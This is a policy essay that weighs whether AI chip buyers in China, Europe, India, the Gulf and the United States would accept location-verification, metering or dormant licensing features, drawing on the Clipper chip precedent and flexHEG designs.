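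CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites Reuters' sources as saying that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter mainland China. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the H200 and related licensed chips to China for the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the company gave no public reason.

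### Distrust or industrial policy

China also wants its companies to use Chinese chips, so it would have a reason to restrict imports even if it could prove that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors. Several details suggest that this policy explains more of the H200 delays than fear of backdoors does.

The companies themselves seem keen to buy. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product, with a total list price of over $35 billion. The regulator had questioned Nvidia a year earlier. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland, about three times its price a year before. Scarcity raised that price, so buyers may still have worries, but any discount for distrust was small compared with the premium for getting the chips at all.

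Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use the H200s for training models and to prefer Chinese processors for inference, which means running the trained models. That fits industrial policy, because Chinese chips cannot yet match the H200 in training. Security may be another reason. Inference serves the public and handles users' data, so a remote shutdown or a leak would do more immediate harm there than during training.

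The Chinese government's public complaints in late 2026 were about trade. In Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*, a foreign ministry spokesman accuses Washington of "economic coercion" and of abusing export controls, but does not mention backdoors. He raised the issue again on 4 December, warning against a "technological iron curtain". Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Alibaba was by then training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and that DeepSeek was reportedly using Huawei's. New American restrictions had given both companies another reason to use Chinese chips.

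The two motives are hard to separate completely, because a dormant licensing feature would make dependence on American chips more dangerous. Washington can now cut off China's supply of new American chips, but those already in Chinese data centres keep working. With a licensing feature, it might be able to stop those too. This would be a convenient argument for a government that already favours domestic chips, and this time the government could cite the feature's published design as evidence.

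No Nvidia chip is known to contain a dormant licensing feature, so this evidence does not measure how many sales one would lose. The 1 per cent and 5 per cent losses in the earlier cost example are still guesses. But China's behaviour shows that a government can block far more than 5 per cent of orders for a product its own companies want.

### Europe, India and the Gulf

European fears of an American kill switch grew sharply in 2026, but they were mostly about cloud services and AI models. By mid-June, Euronews' *Washington, Anthropic, and the AI kill switch* (2026) was asking whether Europe could become technologically independent. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, linked a wave of European and British measures on technological sovereignty to a demonstration that Washington could cut off AI. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, wrote that a brief shutoff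 of leading American models made Europe want its own AI more. In August, three in four European businesses feared an American technology kill switch as much as a ransomware attack, according to TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech Kill Switch*.

A cloud provider can cut off a customer immediately because it owns the machines. Owning the chips has so far protected companies from this, but a dormant licensing feature would weaken that protection. European companies that moved their work out of American clouds to avoid being cut off would have particular reason to object.

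Buyers who distrust the chips might buy them anyway. In November 2026, when Nvidia was investigating whether Chinese intelligence had targeted its chief executive, reporters asked European officials whether they still trusted the company. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the EU's latest semiconductor plan, said Europe had no alternative, according to Știrile ProTV's *Europa nu are alternative la Nvidia*. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the EU should cooperate on AI chips only with highly trusted partners. Yet she described the United States as traditionally Europe's closest partner and acknowledged that Europe depends on a few American companies, according to UA.News' *Virkkunen urges cooperation on AI chips only with highly trusted partners*.

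The alternatives will take years to build. The EU Chips Act aims to raise Europe's share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 per cent by 2030, but Kellerman cites an estimate that the share will reach only 11.7 per cent. Even a factory in Dresden would not help much if it made chips designed in California with the same feature.

The Indian evidence is thinner. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column of 22 November, warns that a foreign chipmaker might have to switch off the semiconductors in an active defence system to comply with export controls. He suspects that the next generation of exported chips may contain a switch that customers don't know about. He also writes that telemetry, the readings a chip gives of its own condition, can "kill" it remotely, though he then explains that the command has to come from firmware or a management system. He acknowledges that there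 is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to disabling chips over an export violation. The column shows that the worry has reached India's business press, but not what Indian buyers will do.

Gulf buyers have accepted some oversight in return for access to chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, if they met strict security and reporting requirements. But they would otherwise have received no such chips, and reporting is a much smaller concession than letting the US government shut down a data centre.

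### The dispute in the United States

American trade and cybersecurity groups raise objections on buyers' behalf. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposed the original Chip Security Act, points out that American and allied governments would use the same chips as everyone else, so an attacker who broke the location mechanism might find sensitive military or business sites. If the chips also contained a kill switch, the attacker might be able to shut them down, perhaps in hospitals. Older chips could keep the weakness long after their makers had fixed it in new ones.

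The Center also expects that the extra components will use power and reduce performance, and that buyers will turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association argues that rushing to mandate unproven security features could damage global trust in American chips.

Supporters think verification would increase sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a government that cannot track chips has to choose between tolerating smuggling and restricting exports to whole regions. Broad restrictions also drive customers towards Chinese suppliers. If buyers could prove where their chips were, Washington could safely approve more exports. The Action Fund adds that chipmakers have a financial interest in objecting, because they earn money from every chip sold, including those smugglers later divert.

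Six companies made the commercial case in a letter to congressional leaders in June 2026. NBC News Clone's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that they expected faster export approvals, larger deals and access to new markets. The chief executive of one signatory, GeoComply, which checks users' locations for streaming and betting services, said verification would let honest buyers prove their compliance. The signatories, who also included Multibeam and Fortaegis, would probably profit from a requirement to verify chips, so the letter is weak evidence of what chip buyers want. The Gulf licences are better evidence, although they do not show that American officials would have refused the exports without the reporting conditions.

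The two sides are often talking about different features. Opponents' most serious warnings are about remote shutdown, which the Act's supporters say it does not require. Opponents' claims of added power use and lost performance are also doubtful for a location check that runs as software on existing hardware. But supporters defend the Act on the grounds that a location check cannot stop a chip or see its work, which is not true of a licensing feature. Their argument about opening markets applies to chips with a dormant licence check only if Washington would approve exports because of that feature and foreign buyers would still want the chips.

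### The Clipper chip

Both sides cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed to encrypt telephone calls while letting the government listen to them. The White House announced the plan publicly in April 1993, but the encryption method was classified. The chip relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key.

Each chip had its own permanent key. Two government agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury, each held half. A wiretap would work as follows:

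1. Two phones agree on a temporary key for the call.
2. The chip encrypts the call. It also sends a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contains the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key, and the chip's serial number.
3. The police record the call and use a key common to all Clipper chips to read the serial number.
4. They show their legal authority to both agencies, which release their halves of that chip's permanent key.
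5. The police combine the halves, unlock the temporary key and listen to the call.

The receiving chip would not decrypt a call if the access field was missing or invalid. It tested validity with a checksum, a short number calculated from the other data. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the 16-bit checksum was too short, because a random field had a one in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could try random fields until one worked, then encrypt messages that the police could not unlock. Blaze measured 38 milliseconds per attempt, so this took about 42 minutes on average, which was too slow for most phone calls but practical for stored messages. With a 32-bit checksum, it would have taken more than five years.

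The flaw Blaze found let users keep the government out. Later accounts often get this wrong. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, for example, writes that the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The more direct lesson for a dormant feature is that one small design choice, which nobody can change after manufacture, may let owners escape control.

Buyers showed little interest. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip, according to the Center, and the government was its main customer. Free encryption software was already available, and foreign customers had no reason to want a phone whose calls American agencies could decrypt. By 1996 the government had largely abandoned the plan. The published flaw damaged Clipper's reputation, but opposition was strong before Blaze discovered it, so a longer checksum would probably not have saved the chip.

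The Action Fund argues that Clipper is a poor comparison for location checks because the checks need no new hardware, they do not read the user's data, and companies would run them openly. These are good reasons for a software check, though Clipper was less secret than the Action Fund suggests. The same reasons apply less well to a dormant licence check.

| | Clipper | Location check in software | Dormant licence check |
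|---|---|---|---|
| Needs new hardware | Yes | No | Usually, if it must resist physical attack |
| Exposes the user's data | Yes, the content of calls | Only the chip's identity and location | No |
| Can stop the device | Only if the access field is invalid | No | Yes |
| Who controls it | Two agencies of one government | Mainly companies | Depends on who holds the keys |
| Alternatives for buyers | Many | Few for frontier AI | Few for frontier AI |

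A dormant licence check is most similar to Clipper in the trust it could require from users. If all of a licensing scheme's key holders answered to Washington, users would have to trust one government with the whole key, as with Clipper.

The biggest difference from the Clipper chip is that buyers of AI chips may have fewer alternatives. In 1994 someone who disliked Clipper could use another product, but a European company that wants to train a frontier model may have to buy Nvidia's chips whatever it thinks of them. Chips with a dormant feature could therefore sell much better than Clipper even if buyers trusted them no more, at least until those buyers found another supplier.

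## What sellers can do to satisfy buyers

Buyers who distrust a dormant feature can postpone orders, demand discounts or fund a competitor, even if they have no alternative to the chip. To prevent this, a seller has to address four reasons for distrust: the feature can do harm, someone else controls it, the buyer cannot check it, and the buyer may not be compensated if it is misused. No single assurance addresses all four, and some of the assurances buyers would value most would make the feature useless to a regulator.

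### Letting the buyer check the chip

Full disclosure is the cheapest assurance a seller can offer. Before the sale, the seller publishes what the feature can do, what keeps it off, who can activate it and on what grounds. The buyer can then estimate the risk and negotiate the price. However, an American buyer who knew about the feature has a weaker claim to compensation if the government activates it. Buyers also cannot tell from the disclosure whether the chip has a second, undisclosed circuit.

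Open designs let outside experts look for one. Petrie and colleagues want the whole flexHEG design to be open source, including the firmware. A buyer could then check the firmware in four steps:

1. Compile the published source code.
2. Calculate the fingerprint of the result.
3. Ask the chip to attest to the fingerprint of the firmware it is running.
4. Compare the two.

If they match, the chip is running the published code, provided that the root of trust reported honestly.

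Even a published design can hide a weakness. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US government made a standard in 2006, used published constants whose origin nobody had explained. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore proposes that designers justify every choice to experts from rival countries, or design the parts with them from the start. It predicts that reviews of existing designs will work better for firmware and processor logic than for tamper-proof enclosures, because physical security is a less established science.

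Two open projects could supply parts of a root of trust. Google and the non-profit lowRISC launched OpenTitan, a complete security chip with published circuits and firmware, in 2019. Google announced in February 2025 that production had begun. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started in 2022, is a smaller block that chipmakers can put inside their own processors. A later version adds quantum-resistant signatures. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending either design into a guarantee processor and encouraging companies to publish the security modules they already have, such as Nvidia's GPU System Processor.

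An open root of trust gives the buyer a better reason to believe the chip's attestations, but it proves little about the finished accelerator. The factory may have altered the circuits, and the design of the tens of billions of transistors around the open block remains secret and could include another off-switch. A root of trust also checks who signed the firmware, not whether the firmware is harmless, so it would load a licence check that had a valid signature.

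Independent teardowns can show whether the silicon matches the design. A buyer needs to check for added functions, rather than for the removal of a governance feature as a regulator would. This requires the design of the whole chip, which a chipmaker may refuse to share. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the governance circuits in separate blocks that the maker can publish, though this leaves the rest of the chip unexamined. The buyer should also take samples from its own deliveries, because an agency targeting one customer would have no reason to alter anyone else's chips. *International Security Applications* proposes letting security researchers obtain randomly selected devices to attack.

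Two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for a chip that locks down if the processors' outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly leak data or exempt a chip from the rules. But either could stop the chip by making its own processor disagree, so this arrangement reduces the fear of spying but increases the fear of a shutdown. *International Security Applications* also considers having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips. It rejects having each bloc build the other's guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

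The buyer will also want to check the feature's state at any time, using tools the seller does not control. A signed record of every activation and trial would let a cloud company show its customers that nobody had restricted its chips. Petrie and colleagues would also like authorities to be able to prove which licences they had issued. These measures provide evidence about the past and present, but the buyer's main worry is what a future government will do.

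### Limiting what the feature can do

In the verification-only version of flexHEG, which cannot stop a chip's work, the owner knows in advance what each statement will reveal. The guarantee processors can also combine detailed records from thousands of chips into a single broad statement, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, while keeping the records private.

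Location checks can also be designed to reveal less, so that nobody needs to keep a map of the buyer's data centres. A flexHEG chip could contact a trusted server without identifying itself, time the reply, and sign a statement confirming only that it was in a permitted area. If the server did the timing instead, the chip could delay its answer so that the result confirmed the right region but little more.

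An early flexHEG that had to accept updates probably could not rule out an update that required reporting to the authorities. If owners can refuse updates, nobody can add a reporting rule to a chip without its owner's consent. Petrie and colleagues therefore conclude that the best way to protect privacy is probably to use the chips for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and to avoid forced updates.

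This argument holds for the chip itself, but a government could still pass a law requiring owners to provide the proof. The paper accepts this and replies that a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. Also, if updates are voluntary, some owners will leave security flaws unpatched.

Buyers have most to fear from a tamper response that permanently disables the chip, because no later licence could undo it. The flexHEG design separates this response from the guarantee processor. Anyone who takes a chip apart can check whether a wire connects the two, and no update can add one later, so the separation is more reliable than a promise written in firmware. The separation does not prevent false alarms or stop anyone from refusing to renew a licence. An intruder could trigger the response by damaging the enclosure, but could also destroy the chip directly.

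For chips that need a licence, the baseline rules described earlier would always allow work on small clusters. Petrie and colleagues compare these rules to a bill of rights. They would set the size limit near the computing power that malicious actors could get anyway, for example from consumer chips, because blocking smaller clusters would achieve little.

Authorities could permanently sign some tasks as safe, such as common scientific simulations and approved models. Larger clusters could still run these "irrevocably allowed workloads" after a licence had expired. In the earlier example, an operator of 20,000 chips would lose $430 million if they all stopped halfway through their lives. If 80 per cent of the chips were running these workloads, the loss would fall to $86 million.

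That protection would weaken as customers moved to newer models. A modified version of an approved model would presumably need its own signature, and an authority in a dispute with the buyer might not provide one. It is also unclear who should sign. A state that could approve its own workloads could exempt itself from the rules, but very few workloads might be approved if every state had to agree. *International Security Applications* suggests that a generous baseline could persuade states to accept rules they cannot veto, though major states would still object to losing frontier research indefinitely.

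### Giving the buyer a say, time and money

Giving buyers a vote on activation addresses their fear that someone else controls the feature. Thousands of customers cannot each hold a key, so their governments or a trade association would have to represent them. Under the three-of-five rule described earlier, one representative could not block an activation, but it would see the command before deciding whether to sign and could warn the owners.

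Advance notice that the features will be switched on gives a chip's owner time to move work elsewhere or go to court, though 30 days may not be enough to find other chips during a shortage. A delay built into the chip protects the owner better than one promised in a contract, because Congress can override the contract. But the delay would require the regulator to give up its fastest response to an emergency.

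Besides putting expiry dates on restrictions, the seller could put one on the dormant feature itself, so that it is permanently disabled if nobody activates it within, say, four years. This would appeal to buyers and help the chips' resale value. But if the chips lasted six years, the regulator would have no control over them for the last two. The feature would also need a clock that owners could not set forward to make it expire early.

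Compensation and buy-backs are the only assurances that give the buyer recourse after the harm is done. A seller could promise to buy back any chip that the authorities stopped, at its current value. This promise is credible if the authorities stop a few customers' chips, but not if they activate the features across the board. Buying back a million half-used chips at $21,500 each would cost $21.5 billion. Buying back eight million, roughly Nvidia's annual sales in the earlier estimate, would cost $172 billion, about one and a half times the company's revenue in its latest quarter. A government would probably have to guarantee the payments. Money would also be of limited use to a buyer who could not find replacement chips, and of very little use to a state that wanted them for its armed forces.

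### Promises that would defeat the purpose

Sellers could reassure buyers most by promising each owner a veto over activation. A key holder with no stake in the decision might refuse one legitimate activation in ten, but an owner facing a restriction would almost always refuse. A veto therefore works only for features that owners may want to activate, such as a meter that lets a company prove it has kept to a limit.

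A seller could instead offer to burn a fuse that permanently disables the feature. The buyer would then have no reason to fear that feature, but the chip would be no easier to regulate than an ordinary one. If any buyer could ask for this, those planning to break a future rule would have the strongest reason to do so.

Sellers' remaining option is to keep the feature available and promise to use it only in certain ways. If the promise is in updatable firmware, whoever can update the firmware can also change the promise. Petrie and Aarne note that a firm commitment needs a part of the design that nobody can modify, which again means that nobody can fix flaws in that part.

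Sellers could avoid this problem by starting with strict rules and only loosening them, as described earlier, because it would then be safe to let owners refuse updates. But a dormant feature starts with no restrictions, so the same arrangement would keep it off for good.

A seller can still promise limits that are simple enough to build into the circuits. The chip could require 14 days' notice before activation, end every activation after 90 days unless the key holders renewed it, and lack any means of remote destruction. The regulator could still use the feature, but it would have to wait to turn it on and get renewals to keep it on. Vaguer promises, such as never using the feature in a trade dispute, would depend on the law and on who holds the keys.

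### Three packages for three buyers

A seller could offer three packages. The first includes only attestation, which lets the chip prove its identity, firmware and approximate location, and its governance hardware cannot stop the chip from working. The second adds a dormant meter that needs the buyer's approval to activate. The third and strictest adds a licensing feature controlled by a quorum of states. This feature allows all work while dormant, but its permissions expire, so an owner cannot avoid activation by ignoring it.

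The table compares how three kinds of buyer might respond. The entries are judgements about each buyer's interests, not survey results.

| Package | Cloud firm in an allied country | Rival state | Domestic laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation only | Likely to accept, especially for faster deliveries | Might accept at known civilian sites | Likely to accept, since it also helps protect models |
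| Metering with the buyer's vote | Might accept if customers' work stays private | Might accept if its rivals activate their meters too | Might accept in order to prove limits on training |
| Licensing under a state quorum | Only if its own government can keep the chips running | Only with a veto over new rules | Likely to resist foreign control over its research |

The cloud firm mainly fears an interruption that would break its contracts with customers, and attestation cannot cause one. Metering could expose how much computing its customers use, so the firm would want to report only totals. Licensing becomes tolerable if a signature from any one of several governments is enough to renew permissions, because the firm's own government could then keep its chips running. But a friendly government could also shield the firm from a restriction that all the others supported.

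A rival state would distrust attestation signed with an American company's keys, and might never allow it at military sites. It has more reason to accept metering, because it could insist that its rivals activate their meters at the same time. Persuading states to accept licensing is much harder. *International Security Applications* warns that a state might secretly find a way around the rules, then refuse to sign any change that would remove its advantage. Other states might reject the whole system because of that possibility.

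The same paper argues that agreements based on verification may be more stable, using a simple model of two rival blocs. Let keeping to the agreement be worth 1 and winning an AI race 1.5. The first side to break the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning, unless the race ends in catastrophe, which has probability *c*. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth

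*0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − c)*.

This is less than 1 if *c* is above about 11 per cent, close to the paper's 10 per cent. If the other side can respond quickly enough to cut the first side's chance of winning to 60 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth at most 0.9, whatever the risk of catastrophe. A verification agreement allows that quick response, because no chip prevents the other side from abandoning the rules too. With enforced rules, the other side would first have to unlock its own chips. The model leaves out a great deal, including how long each side would take to notice a violation.

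A domestic laboratory is mainly concerned about its own government, its competitors and the secrecy of its methods. It could use metering for what Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting, which means showing that its declared workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centres, leaving no room for a secret training run. Licensing would be hard for both the laboratory and Congress to accept if foreign parties held keys. Requiring licences only for the largest training runs would interfere less with the laboratory's work, though those runs may matter most to it. Petrie requires that nobody be able to misuse the security blocks in his off-switch design to stop legitimate work, but he doesn't say who decides what is legitimate.

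Attestation is the only package that all three buyers might accept without major changes. Licensing is the only one that can stop an unwilling owner, but it is most needed for the owners least likely to agree to it. A seller could put attestation and a dormant meter in every chip and reserve licensing for exports that a government would otherwise refuse, so that buyers who accept licensing at least get chips they could not otherwise buy.

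### Features in exchange for easier exports

In December 2024, CNAS proposed that the US Commerce Department should, by default, approve chip exports to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates if the chips have secure location verification, and refuse them if they don't. The scheme could later cover offline licensing. CNAS did not advocate the ability to shut chips down at will, and suggested that issuing these licences could require several governments and companies to agree. A buyer might object that refusing to renew a licence would also shut the chips down, though more slowly.

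The exchange could make commercial sense. In the earlier example, a buyer who saw a 2 per cent chance of losing a half-used chip would want $430 off the price. Ninety days of a chip's use is worth about $2,100 by the estimate used for compensation, so an export licence that arrived 18 days sooner would offset that $430. If the buyer thought the chance was 20 per cent, the licence would have to arrive about six months sooner.

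The best recent evidence concerns Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. In November 2026, BIS began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing a higher risk of diversion. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks faced another layer of compliance, but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers win approval.

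That shows a willingness to make the exchange, but not that the exchange has taken place. Nvidia, not BIS, requires neoclouds to use the tool, and Martin does not report that BIS granted any licence in return. Fleet Intelligence also cannot stop a chip, so a company's acceptance of it is weak evidence that the company would accept a licence check. However, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's view that the programme is a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

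The Gulf approvals of November 2025 are closer to a completed exchange, since the United States did authorise the sales, but the conditions concerned security and reporting, not a dormant feature. Attestation also has some support outside the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes it as an alternative to restricting access to AI models that anyone can download, though this is the adviser's own argument and not an offer from Brazil.

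An exchange also has to outlast the government that offers it. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which attached security requirements to data centres in a middle tier of countries. The Trump administration said in May that it would rescind the framework. A chipmaker that needs years to add a feature cannot rely on an incentive that can disappear within months. But if the Chip Security Act made location verification compulsory in every exported chip, having it would no longer earn any buyer special treatment.

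A dormant licensing feature also suits the government's side of the exchange poorly. It would not hinder a smuggler until someone activated it, so an export agency worried about diversion would prefer a licence requirement that applied from the day of sale. A dormant feature makes more sense if the agency trusts the current buyer but worries about a later change of government or a future treaty. Even then, the buyer would have to decide whether easier access to the chips was worth depending on someone else to renew the chips' permissions.
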